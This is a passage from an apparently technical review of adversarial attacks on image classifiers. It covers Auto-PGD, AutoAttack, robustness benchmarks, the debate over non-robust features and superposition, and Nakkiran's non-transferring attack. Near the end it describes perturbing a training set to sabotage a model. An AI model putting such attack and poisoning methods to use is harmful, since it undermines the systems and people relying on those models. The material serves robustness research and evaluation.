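### Auto-PGD

The other weakness Croce and Hein identified is the fixed step size. Large steps can keep jumping back and forth over the best value, and very small ones may not get far enough. The best step size also differs from model to model, so the result depends on how carefully someone tuned the attack.

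Their alternative, Auto-PGD, begins with large steps and reduces them when progress stalls. The user chooses only the total number of steps. Each update has two parts:

u = P(xₖ + η·direction)

xₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ + 0.75(u − xₖ) + 0.25(xₖ − xₖ₋₁)),

where η is the step size and P is the projection onto the allowed images. The point u is where ordinary PGD would go next. Auto-PGD goes three quarters of the way there and adds a quarter of its previous move. This added part is called momentum. If a pixel value has just gone up and the gradient now points down, the two moves partly cancel, which reduces zigzagging.

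The step size starts at 2ε, the full width of the L∞ ball, so a single step could carry a pixel value from one limit to the other. Auto-PGD reviews the step size at fixed checkpoints. In a run of 100 steps, they come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The early stages are longer to give the search time to explore, and the later ones are shorter because it is refining a result. At a checkpoint, Auto-PGD halves the step size in either of two cases:

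- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The best loss so far has not improved since the last checkpoint, and the step size did not change there.

The second rule detects a search that makes no overall progress even though most of its steps raise the loss, because the remaining steps can cancel those gains. After each halving, the search resumes from the point with the highest loss so far. With ε = 8/255, five halvings reduce the step size from 16/255 to 0.5/255.

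Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with ordinary PGD on 43 defended models, giving each attack 100 steps and five restarts. They ran six versions of PGD, using three step sizes, each with and without momentum. The version with momentum and a step size of ε/4 was most often the strongest. The table shows the average robust accuracy after each attack, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

| Attack | Cross-entropy | CW | DLR |
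|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with momentum, step ε/4 | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| Auto-PGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

The choice of loss mattered more than the step rule. Replacing cross-entropy lowered average accuracy by 4.4 to 5.5 percentage points, while replacing PGD with Auto-PGD lowered it by only 0.8 to 1.9. CW and DLR had similar averages, but CW was as much as 21 points weaker than DLR on one model and never more than 5 points stronger. For models trained to resist L2 attacks, the choice of loss made hardly any difference.

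Auto-PGD beat all six versions of PGD on 32 of the 43 models with cross-entropy, 37 with CW and 35 with DLR. Where it lost, the winner was mostly PGD with a fixed step of 2ε, which did much worse than smaller steps on most other models. Steps that large move pixel values from one side of their range to the other. Croce and Hein call the resulting search an "informed random search" and suspect that it wins where the gradient is a poor guide.

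### Gradient masking and AutoAttack

Gradient masking means that a model's gradients are useless to an attacker even though adversarial examples exist nearby. Vanishing gradients are one form of it. Another occurs in networks whose output jumps, such as k-winners-take-all networks, in which each layer keeps its k largest values and sets the others to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values survive, so the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the output one step away. A defence can mask gradients without its designers realising it, and they will then report high robust accuracy because their attack failed.

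Square Attack, by Andriushchenko and colleagues, gets around gradient masking because it doesn't use gradients. It changes random square patches of the image, computes the attacker's loss from the scores the model returns, and keeps a change only if the loss improves. This normally takes many more queries than a gradient attack, but a flat or jagged loss surface hinders it much less.

Croce and Hein included it in AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks:

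- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy.
- Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss, aimed in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
- FAB, a gradient attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, also with nine targets.
- Square Attack, with 5,000 queries to the model.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Combining them helps even when their success rates are similar, because they often succeed on different images. They also return different kinds of example. FAB stops at or very near the decision boundary, whereas PGD on cross-entropy keeps reducing the probability of the true class after the predicted label has changed.

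In 2020 Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Of the 49 deterministic classifiers, all but one were less accurate under AutoAttack than the original papers had reported. The original evaluation of the one exception had used 180 restarts of 200 steps each. Thirteen models lost more than 10 percentage points and eight lost more than 30. One MNIST model fell from a reported 64.25% to zero. Defences that add randomness to the classifier did no better, losing more than 10 points in seven of nine tests.

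Five of the models show how differently the attacks can behave. All figures are percentages of test images still classified correctly.

| Model | No attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 98.53 | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 | 89.62 |
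| Atzmon's model, CIFAR-10 | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| A defended ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.40 |
| k-winners-take-all, CIFAR-10 | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.40 |

The ResNet-110 is the most striking case, since Auto-PGD failed on nearly every image with cross-entropy but succeeded on all of them with targeted DLR. Atzmon's model shows the same pattern with a smaller gap. On the k-winners-take-all network, FAB found no adversarial examples and Square Attack did best. A longer run of Square Attack, with 10,000 queries and 10 restarts, cut accuracy to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images, so even AutoAttack's standard settings had missed many adversarial examples.

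These results support the universality claim for Mądry's CIFAR-10 model, where the three gradient attacks came within half a point of one another. The claim fails for networks in general, because the ResNet-110 withstood one first-order attack almost completely and another not at all. On Mądry's MNIST model, Square Attack found more adversarial examples than any gradient attack. The gradient attacks had therefore missed examples inside the ball, though this doesn't contradict the claim, which covers only first-order attacks.

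Cross-entropy was the best loss function against the randomised defences. A model with such a defence may classify the same image differently on each run, so it may not repeat its error on an example that only just crosses the decision boundary. Lowering the probability of the true class as far as possible makes the error more likely to recur.

Targeted DLR takes a lot of computation because it aims at nine classes in turn. Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026), in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, describe an untargeted search that needs less computation. It starts with cross-entropy and switches loss partway through. They report that it is almost as effective as the targeted version.

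### Runs that repeat themselves

Running PGD for longer doesn't always make the search more thorough, because it can get stuck in a cycle. With a fixed step size and no momentum, each move depends only on the current point, so a search that returns to an earlier point will repeat the same moves until it stops. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) found in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* that this happens often when PGD fails to find an adversarial example. Typically, the gradient leads towards a point outside the ball. Projection keeps the search on the boundary, where each step overshoots the best point and the next one goes back. Some cycles alternate between two points, while others are longer.

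Doldo and colleagues ran up to 1,000 steps of size ε/4 on 12 defended models from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and stopped each run as soon as a perturbation repeated. Stopping early did not change the measured robust accuracy. It cut computation by about 90% or more on eight models, by a little under half on two, and by less than 2% on the last two, because their runs hardly ever repeated. On one ImageNet model, images that withstood the attack took an average of 91 steps to reach a repeat, so the remaining 909 were unnecessary. Successful attacks usually took only two or three steps.

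They also tried using the saved steps for new random starts. On seven CIFAR models, this lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.34 percentage points. Restarts had helped much more on Mądry's MNIST model, so how much they help depends on the model and the budget.

Doldo and colleagues also report that plain PGD is often stronger than Auto-PGD. With cross-entropy for both attacks, plain PGD gave lower accuracy on five of the seven models, by more than 7 points on four of them. But at least one of the Auto-PGD figures looks doubtful. For a CIFAR-10 network trained with extra unlabelled images, they report 69.35% accuracy under Auto-PGD and 62.02% under plain PGD. Croce and Hein had already reduced the same network's accuracy to 61.74% using Auto-PGD with the same loss and ε and no more steps. The large gaps may therefore come from how Doldo and colleagues ran Auto-PGD, so they are weak evidence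 that the method itself is worse.

Their comparison of plain PGD with AutoAttack is more informative. PGD's estimate of robust accuracy was within 1 percentage point of the published AutoAttack result on four of the five ImageNet models, but the difference was up to 3 points on CIFAR-10 and up to 7 on CIFAR-100. So plain PGD can come quite close to AutoAttack, the stronger test, on adversarially trained models with usable gradients.

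Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, examined whether the path of a PGD run can be used to judge how robust a model is. The study is small, with one network of two convolutional layers, 20-step attacks, and 3,000 images per model from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. It compares an ordinary version of the network with two adversarially trained versions, with ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.2. The two adversarially trained versions had similar loss curves, ending at average losses of 0.388 and 0.440, but their robust accuracies were 8.35% and 68.24%. Durgule concludes that loss curves are a poor guide to robustness.

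That comparison mixes two budgets, since the loss curves come from attacks with ε = 0.1 and the accuracies from attacks with ε = 0.2. At ε = 0.1 the two models had robust accuracies of 72.98% and 75.26%, so one would expect similar loss curves. Durgule's measurements of gradient direction are stronger evidence. At the start of the attack, successive gradients had an average cosine similarity of 0.76 in the first model and 0.20 in the second, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Two models can therefore be about equally robust at a given budget even though the gradient turns much more sharply along the attack path in one of them.

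Durgule found that the step at which an image is first misclassified separates the models better. This measure clearly distinguishes the ordinary network, which mostly failed at the first step. The two trained models have less room to differ, because at ε = 0.1 about 85% and 89% of the images they had classified correctly survived even the attack with three restarts.

### The RobustBench leaderboard

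*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, is a public ranking of defended models that uses AutoAttack as its standard test. To limit gradient masking, it accepts only models that generally have non-zero input gradients, involve no randomness, and don't run an optimisation loop while classifying. The organisers also invite adaptive attacks, which are designed to exploit the weaknesses of a particular defence, because defenders might otherwise learn to beat AutoAttack without making their models more robust. The aim is to list the lowest robust accuracy found for each model.

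The top model for CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255 is a WideResNet-94-16 that Bartoldson and colleagues published in 2024. Its accuracy is 93.68% on ordinary images and 73.71% under attack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists it first. An ordinary WideResNet has 94.78% accuracy on ordinary images and 0% under attack, and Mądry's CIFAR-10 model had 44.04% under attack in Croce and Hein's test. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) found that the 98 defended models in this category averaged 53.44% robust accuracy and were about 7.6 points less accurate on ordinary images than undefended networks of the same or a similar design.

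Bunzel ranks a different model, MeanSparse, first with 75.28%, based on AutoAttack results alone. MeanSparse modifies an already trained network by damping small variations in its internal values. RobustBench gives it 73.10% and ranks it second, probably because another attack found adversarial examples that AutoAttack had missed. The 2.18-point difference is larger than MeanSparse's lead over the Bartoldson model in Bunzel's ranking.

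## What a new model learns from PGD examples

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) introduced the test for learnable content in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They used PGD to push every training image towards another class and relabelled it as that class, so a picture of a dog might look unchanged but have the label "frog". A new model trained only on these images got 44% to 63% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images right, compared with 10% for guessing. The accuracy depended on how they chose the target classes.

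### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the image looks. They rescale each feature to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, two quantities describe a feature:

usefulness = E[ y·f(x) ]

robust usefulness = E[ minimum over allowed δ of y·f(x + δ) ]

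A feature f is useful if the first quantity is positive, which means that f tends to be higher for class 1 than for class −1. It is robust if the second quantity is also positive, which means that f still points to the right class on average after the attacker has changed it as much as the budget allows. A useful, non-robust feature predicts the label on ordinary images, but an attacker can make it point to the wrong class on average.

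The definitions are easiest to apply to a linear feature, w·x plus a constant. With an L2 budget of ε, an attacker can lower y·f(x) by at most ε‖w‖₂. Because of the rescaling, ‖w‖₂ equals 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the images along the direction of w. Therefore

robust usefulness = usefulness − ε/σ.

Two features with a usefulness of 0.3 predict the label equally well, but they can differ in robustness if the images vary much less along one of them. With a budget of 0.5, a feature with a σ of 5 has a robust usefulness of 0.2, so it is robust. If σ is 1, the robust usefulness is −0.2, and the attacker can reverse the feature. Ilyas and colleagues prove a related result for two classes that follow bell curves. For a fixed total variance, an attacker can do the least damage when the data vary equally in all directions.

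Ordinary training favours any feature that predicts the label, so a model will use both robust and non-robust features. Adversarial training discourages the use of non-robust features, because the attacker manipulates them during training to make the model misclassify inputs.

### Random labels and shifted labels

Ilyas and colleagues built two relabelled datasets. For the random-label set, they drew a random target class for each image. For the shifted-label set, they moved every class to the next one in the list, so deer were relabelled as dogs and dogs as frogs. They then ran targeted L2 PGD against an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 for 100 steps of length 0.1. The CIFAR-10 budget was ε = 0.5, enough to change each pixel value by about 2.3/255 if spread evenly. They repeated the experiment with ε = 3 on Restricted ImageNet, which sorts some of the ImageNet classes into nine broad groups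 such as dogs, birds and insects.

Crawford and colleagues replicated the CIFAR-10 experiment in 2026. The table shows accuracy on ordinary test images with their correct labels.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, replication by Crawford and colleagues | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 94.1% | 96.6% |
| Random-label set | 63.3% | 62.0% | 87.9% |
| Shifted-label set | 43.7% | 33.4% | 64.4% |

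The replication's shifted-label result is ten points lower than the original, but still more than three times chance. Results on CIFAR-10 are easier to interpret than those on Restricted ImageNet because CIFAR-10's classes are equally large. In Restricted ImageNet, the dog group covers 118 of the original classes and the frog group only three, so it is harder to say what a model would score without having learned anything. Ilyas and colleagues also tested their CIFAR-10 models on CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected test set. The models scored 55% after random-label training and 44% after shifted-label training.

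In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the same team argue that the new model would have done no better than chance if PGD had only exploited quirks of the first model. They accept that some adversarial examples come from "bugs", such as overfitting to a limited training set, rather than from predictive patterns. But they argue that fixing the bugs would not eliminate adversarial examples, because models would still use non-robust features.

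### Why the shifted labels make a stronger test

The random-label result has another possible explanation. A small perturbation can shift a robust feature slightly without reversing it. Engstrom and colleagues give the example of a feature that is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with an attacker who can change it by 0.1. With random labels, half of the images labelled "cat" are real cats, whose feature rises to 1.1, and half are dogs, whose feature rises to −0.9. The feature therefore averages 0.1 across images labelled "cat" and, by the same reasoning, −0.1 across images labelled "dog". A new model could learn from this weak but correct signal without using any non-robust feature.

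In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured how much this could matter. Goh trained a linear classifier on the random-label set using only the ten features of a robust linear model, and it got 23.5% of the CIFAR-10 test images right. Goh compares this with a total of 88%, but that appears to be the Restricted ImageNet result. The corresponding CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%. Since guessing gives 10%, leaked robust features could explain at least 13.5 of the 53.3 points above chance, or about a quarter. The share could be larger, because a deep network could use robust features that a linear model can't.

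A nudge of this size doesn't help when the labels are shifted. If cats and dogs swap labels, every image labelled "cat" is a dog whose feature has risen only to −0.9, so the robust feature is matched with the wrong label throughout the dataset. A model that relied on it would call ordinary cats dogs. In Goh's test on the shifted-label set, the robust features gave 6.81% accuracy, below chance. Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the accuracy on that set.

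The new model's errors also help to separate the two kinds of feature. Someone who learned the shifted-label set by looking at the pictures would call every ordinary dog a frog. Ilyas and colleagues' model gave the true label for 43.7% of test images and the shifted label for 16.2%. It relied more on the perturbations, even though the visible content of the training images had consistently supported the shifted labels.

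The result was the opposite when the perturbations came from attacking an adversarially trained model. A new model trained on that shifted-label set gave the true label for only 5.8% of test images and the shifted label for 65.5%. One trained on the random-label set gave the true label for 25.2%. The attack algorithm and the original images were the same, so what the new model learned depended on which model had supplied the gradients.

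### The link with transfer

Ilyas and colleagues use the same idea to explain transfer. Two models trained on similar data are likely to learn similar non-robust features, so a perturbation that changes those features for one model should also affect the other. If so, an architecture that learns a lot from ResNet-50's adversarial examples should also be easily fooled by them, because learning from the examples and being fooled by them both depend on using the same features as ResNet-50.

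Ilyas et al. trained five architectures on the shifted-label set and measured their accuracy on ordinary images. They also trained each architecture in the usual way and counted how often ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled it. The architectures that learned more from the shifted-label set were also fooled more often, even when only predictions of the target class were counted. This supports a link between how well adversarial examples transfer to an architecture and how much it can learn from them, though five architectures are few, and some may just resemble ResNet-50 more than others. Preetum Nakkiran's attack, which is designed to avoid examples that transfer, also supports the link, since new models learn almost nothing from its examples.

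If transferability and learnable content are correlated, an attack that produces more transferable examples should usually produce examples from which a new model learns more. An attacker who wants the examples to work on other models would then have reason to prefer searches that change features those models share.

### Is the new model copying the old one?

The wrong labels in these datasets aren't arbitrary, because a trained model helped produce the images they're attached to. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) argued that the experiment is therefore a form of model distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs.

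A model can learn from wrong labels without any adversarial perturbations. Wallace trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for two passes through the data, reaching 63.1% accuracy on the test set, and then used it to label the 50,000 training images. Wallace kept only the 18,768 images it mislabelled, left them unaltered, and trained a new ResNet-18 on them with those wrong labels. The new model reached 49.7% on the test set. In another experiment, a classifier trained on handwritten digits labelled pictures of clothing, so a dress might be labelled an 8. A new network trained only on the clothing and these labels recognised 91.04% of real digits.

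Engstrom and colleagues replied that the new model can't simply be copying weights, because the experiment also works when it has a different architecture. It can recover the features that the first model used, but this helps on the test set only if those features predict the labels of new photographs. They see the same process in Wallace's mislabelled images. A half-trained model might label a horse as a frog because the background is green. The new model then learns to associate green with frogs, which is often correct.

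The two experiments also assigned labels differently. In Wallace's, the first model predicted each wrong label from something already in the image. Ilyas and colleagues chose the target first and then altered the image to match it, so the useful connection between image and label had to come from the perturbation. Distillation describes how the information gets from one model to the other, and that information can still be a predictive pattern.

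A smaller experiment by Wallace is harder to reconcile with the feature account. Wallace gave random labels to 32 random points on a plane and trained a network to fit them all. A second network, trained only on adversarial examples for the first, classified 23 of the 32 original points correctly. Random labels have no predictive pattern, so the second network must have recovered part of the first one's decision boundary. But the second network was tested on points the first had memorised, whereas the CIFAR-10 models were tested on images that neither had trained on. Neither of Wallace's networks could be expected to beat chance on new points with random labels.

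### Features that work only with labels

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) accept that non-robust features help a classifier trained with labels, but question whether that makes them real. They argue that a real feature should also help models that learn from images without labels.

Their test used a different dataset from the same 2019 paper. To build it, Ilyas and colleagues took a labelled image and altered a second, randomly chosen image until a trained classifier's internal representations of the two nearly matched. They then gave the altered image the label of the first. With an ordinary classifier, the altered image still looked like its starting point, so the label seemed wrong. A model trained on such images got 87.68% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set. With an adversarially trained classifier, the altered image looked more like the labelled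 image. Li and colleagues treat the two resulting datasets as containing non-robust and robust features, respectively.

Models were trained on each dataset in four ways: ordinary training with labels; contrastive learning, which teaches a model to recognise altered copies of the same image; masked image modelling, which teaches it to fill in hidden patches; and diffusion, which teaches it to remove noise. A linear classifier was then trained on each model's internal representation, and its accuracy was divided by the accuracy obtained after training on natural images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across the four methods was 0.791 for the robust dataset and 0.307 for the non-robust one.

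Transfer depended on the training method too. Adversarial examples transferred well between ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and Inception v3 when all three had been trained with labels. They transferred poorly between models trained by different methods, even when both were ResNet-50s. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to a training method.

This limits the 2019 claim more than it contradicts it. Ilyas and colleagues define usefulness as correlation with the label, so a model trained without labels is unlikely to preserve a faint pattern that is useful mainly for predicting them. It may learn mostly from the visible content, which in the non-robust dataset comes from an unrelated image. The results do show that models learn similar non-robust features mainly when they are trained in similar ways. Li and colleagues also did not run their test on the random-label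 or shifted-label set, where PGD had to stay within a small budget.

Li and colleagues also questioned how much robustness a model gains from ordinary training on the robust dataset. Ilyas and colleagues had found that such a model reached 48.2% accuracy under L2 PGD at ε = 0.25 and 21.85% at ε = 0.5, and they took this robustness as evidence that vulnerability is partly a property of the data. Li and colleagues trained a classifier with labels on their own version of the dataset and measured only 3.52% accuracy under AutoAttack with an L∞ budget of 4/255. Part of the drop comes from the larger budget, since a full L∞ perturbation of 4/255 has an L2 length of about 0.87.

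Crawford and colleagues found a similar gap. At an L∞ budget of 8/255, their model trained on a robust dataset had 2.0% accuracy, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained model. They then used the weaker model to construct another dataset with the same matching procedure. The altered images mostly looked like their starting points, as they do with an ordinary classifier. They infer that the model had again learned non-robust features, because robust features can be built from non-robust ones. Removing non-robust features from a dataset is therefore harder than the 2019 experiment suggested.

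### Superposition

The feature account describes what a perturbation contains, but does not explain how a network represents it or why such a small change has such a large effect. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) look for an explanation in how networks store features.

Each layer of a network produces a list of numbers, called activations. Many researchers assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists. A layer with 20 numbers has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another. But most features are absent from most images, so a network can store many more of them in directions that overlap slightly. This is called superposition. If feature i has strength aᵢ and a direction vᵢ of length 1, the network reads feature j as

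aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ·vⱼ), with the sum over all the other features.

The sum is called interference. It usually stays small on ordinary images because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many together. If 100 features each overlap with the target by 0.05 and the attacker raises each by 0.1, the reading for the target rises by 0.5, although no single feature has changed much.

Gorton and Lewis tested a toy network trained to compress 100 input features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. Making the features rarer led the network to store more of them and generally made it more vulnerable to attack, although vulnerability dipped when the network stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced the number of features stored.

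They could not control superposition directly in a real image classifier, so the evidence there is less direct. They used sparse autoencoders, which try to split a network's activations into separate features. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained ResNet-18s more accurately than those of an ordinary one, which is what one would expect if the trained networks had less superposition. Gorton and Lewis also counted active features in the last group of layers, with these averages over 100,000 images per condition:

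| Images | Active features |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 126 |
| FGSM | 128 |
| PGD | 351 |

PGD's repeated steps therefore affected the network's internals very differently from FGSM's single step. Greater interference would explain the difference, but so might PGD's greater strength as an attack, and the counts alone aren't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, attacked a toy network that decides which of several classes has the most evidence in its input. When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attacks produced no adversarial examples. With fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded, and PGD's perturbations closely matched those predicted from the overlaps between features, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. This match is weaker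 evidence than it looks, because the network is linear and the predicted direction is just the gradient of the difference between two logits, so L2 PGD should find it with or without superposition.

In their transfer experiment, networks trained from different random seeds arranged the input features differently when those features were independent, and attacks transferred between networks 5% of the time. When the features occurred together in a fixed pattern, the networks arranged them in nearly the same way, and transfer rose to 98%. In this set-up, models became vulnerable to the same attacks because the data led them to store features in the same way.

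Stevinson and colleagues also trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and narrowed the layer before the output. When that layer had two dimensions for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the overlaps between classes predicted an attack's side effects on the other logits with a correlation of 0.89, compared with only 0.16 when it had ten dimensions. Some of this gap is expected, because two dimensions leave an attack few directions to take. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability, and present their account as a complement to existing explanations.

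In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) tried to connect the two accounts directly by giving a toy network 30 strong features, meant to be robust, and 70 weak ones, meant to be non-robust. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of rarity tested, while an ordinarily trained network kept all 100 at two of those levels. Dropping features leaves less to store, which would explain why adversarial training reduces superposition. But the weak features had values of at most 0.2, and the attack budget works out to roughly 1 or more, so the attacker could easily overwrite them. The network was also trained to reconstruct its input, not classify it. The experiment therefore demonstrates a possible mechanism, but doesn't show that image classifiers work this way.

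The two accounts disagree about what makes a feature robust. Ilyas and colleagues hold that robustness depends on the data and the allowed perturbations. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which other features overlap with it. The accounts are compatible on most other points, since the first concerns patterns in the data and the second concerns how a network stores them.

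Superposition does not yet explain the relabelling experiment, however. Gorton and Lewis propose that the perturbations activate combinations of features that are useful in their own right, so a new model can learn from them, but they did not test this. In the toy networks of Stevinson and colleagues, features that often occur together interfere little. The features that interfere most with "frog" would then seldom appear in real frog pictures, so learning to associate them with frogs shouldn't help on ordinary images. Their image classifiers fit the proposal better, because similar classes such as cats and dogs had overlapping directions, and a perturbation towards "dog" might contain patterns that real dogs have. Repeating the relabelling experiment with networks that differ only in their amount of superposition would test the explanation directly.

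## An attack built to find examples that do not transfer

The relabelling experiment used examples from ordinary PGD, so its result doesn't show that every adversarial example in a norm ball contains patterns a new model can learn. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, kept the PGD procedure but changed the loss. Within the same budgets, the new search found examples that fooled the attacked model almost every time but rarely transferred to another, and a new model trained on them learned almost nothing about the real classes. Nakkiran concluded that "whether adversarial examples are features or bugs depends on how you find them".

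### The two terms of the loss

An ordinary targeted attack on a model f lowers L(f, x, t), the loss on the target class t. Nakkiran also trains an ensemble of other models f₁, f₂ and so on for the same task, and has the attack lower

L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y),

where y is the true label. The first term is small when f gives the target class a high probability. The second is small when the other models still give the true class a high probability. If the picture shows a dog and the target is "airplane", the search looks for a change that makes f predict "airplane" while the other models still predict "dog". The step and the projection are the same as in PGD, but with ten models in the ensemble each step requires eleven gradients instead of one.

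The idea behind the second term is that f's gradient has two parts. One part follows patterns that predict the target class in real data, and other well-trained models probably use these patterns too. Airplanes usually appear against a blue sky, for example, so this part might make the dog picture slightly bluer. The other part comes from accidents of f's training, such as its random initial weights. Ordinary PGD moves along both parts, so its examples pick up some airplane patterns. The second term discourages this, because a bluer picture would also push the other models towards "airplane".

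Earlier work had found that different models can be vulnerable in some of the same directions. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) estimated that adversarial examples span a space of about 25 dimensions, and that larger spaces of this kind are more likely to overlap between models. Nakkiran's attack has to use directions outside the overlap to find examples that do not transfer.

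### A linear example

Suppose two linear models each take three inputs. Model f has weights (1, 2, 0) and model g has weights (1, 0, 2). Both models use the first input, only f uses the second, and only g uses the third. A positive logit means class A, and both logits are 1 at the starting point.

L2 PGD on f moves against (1, 2, 0), which has length √5, or about 2.24. The logit of f falls by 2.24 per unit of distance, so f changes its answer at a distance of 1/2.24 = 0.447. The logit of g falls by only 0.447 per unit, because g uses only one of the two inputs that change, so g does not change its answer until a distance of 2.24. If the attacker changes only the second input, f changes its answer at 0.5 and g's logit stays the same. This perturbation is 12% longer than the shortest one and leaves the shared input unchanged.

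Nakkiran's loss with g as the only ensemble member behaves slightly differently. At the start, both models give class A a probability of 0.73. The first term pulls against f's weights with a strength of 0.73. The second pulls along g's weights with a strength of 0.27, since g is already fairly sure of A. Together they give

−0.73·(1, 2, 0) + 0.27·(1, 0, 2) = (−0.46, −1.46, 0.54).

The step mainly changes f's private input, but it also raises g's private input, which makes g more certain of A. Nakkiran also considered subtracting the ensemble's gradient towards the target from f's gradient. Here that gives (0, −1.46, 1.46), because the components for the shared input cancel exactly. Nakkiran reports that this version works well for small budgets, while the main loss is easier to optimise for larger ones.

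The table follows each starting direction in a straight line until f flips.

| Direction | Distance at which f flips | g's logit at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PGD on f | 0.447 | 0.80 |
| Nakkiran's loss | 0.480 | 1.18 |
| Second input only | 0.500 | 1.00 |
| Subtracted gradients | 0.707 | 2.00 |

The subtracted version is inefficient because half of its squared length goes into g's private input, which has no effect on f. A larger ensemble reduces the waste. With ten models that each have a private input, the average gradient keeps the full shared weight but only a tenth of each private weight, and f flips at 0.524.

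The ensemble can also protect a model that isn't in it. Let h be an eleventh model of the same kind, with a weight of 1 on the shared input and 2 on its own private input. With an L2 budget of 2.5, ordinary PGD pushes f's logit to −4.6 and h's to −0.1, so it fools both. The best point for Nakkiran's loss with the ten-model ensemble has f at −2.8 and h at 1.6, so it fools f but not h. Moving the shared input towards class A keeps all ten models right with the least perturbation, and it also helps h. Real networks don't divide their inputs so neatly, so experiments are needed to find out how far the protection extends.

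### Results on CIFAR-10

Nakkiran attacked a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, used ten more ResNet18s trained from new random initial weights as the ensemble, and measured transfer on another freshly trained ResNet18. Every attack took ten steps. The L∞ attacks had steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255. The L2 attacks had steps of 0.5 and a budget of 2.5, five times the budget in the original relabelling experiment.

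Nakkiran then repeated the shifted-label version of that experiment with both kinds of example. The last two columns show how often the new model gave ordinary test images their true label and how often it gave them the shifted one.

| Norm | Attack | Success on f | Transfer | True label | Shifted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| L∞ | Nakkiran's | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
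| L2 | PGD | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| L2 | Nakkiran's | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The new loss lowered the attack's success rate on f by at most one percentage point and nearly eliminated transfer. An example counted as transferring only if the new model predicted the target class, so the figures exclude the model's other mistakes.

The new model trained on Nakkiran's examples relied mostly on the visible content of the pictures and classified dogs as frogs. Ilyas and colleagues had seen nearly the same pattern when their perturbations came from an adversarially trained model.

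But the 2.5% figure doesn't prove that the perturbations are free of useful patterns. The second term of the loss rewards changes that make the ensemble more certain of "dog", so the attack may add dog patterns as well as leaving out frog patterns. Either would lead the new model to associate dogs with the label "frog".

Random target labels help here, because neither the visible dog nor any added dog patterns would predict a random label. Crawford and colleagues included random labels when they replicated the attack on CIFAR-10. Training on the non-transferring examples gave 11.3% accuracy on ordinary images, compared with 62.0% for PGD examples and 10% for guessing. With shifted labels, accuracy was 7.8% for the non-transferring examples and 33.4% for PGD examples. The perturbations therefore contain hardly any learnable pattern of the target class, though they may contain patterns of the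 true class. Crawford and colleagues caution that a few target-class patterns may still get in and could be hard to remove entirely. They also found that most of the non-transferring examples stop working after mild random changes to the image, such as cropping.

The difference between the attacks would also matter to someone trying to sabotage a training set. Suppose an attacker perturbs every training image towards the next class but leaves the correct labels in place. This is the shifted-label experiment with every label moved back by one, so Nakkiran's figures apply here too. With L∞ PGD, a model trained on these images would classify 40.4% of ordinary images correctly and assign 23.7% to the previous class, for example calling a cat a bird. With the non-transferring attack, it would classify 75.9% correctly and assign 2.5% to the previous class.

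### Models unlike those in the ensemble

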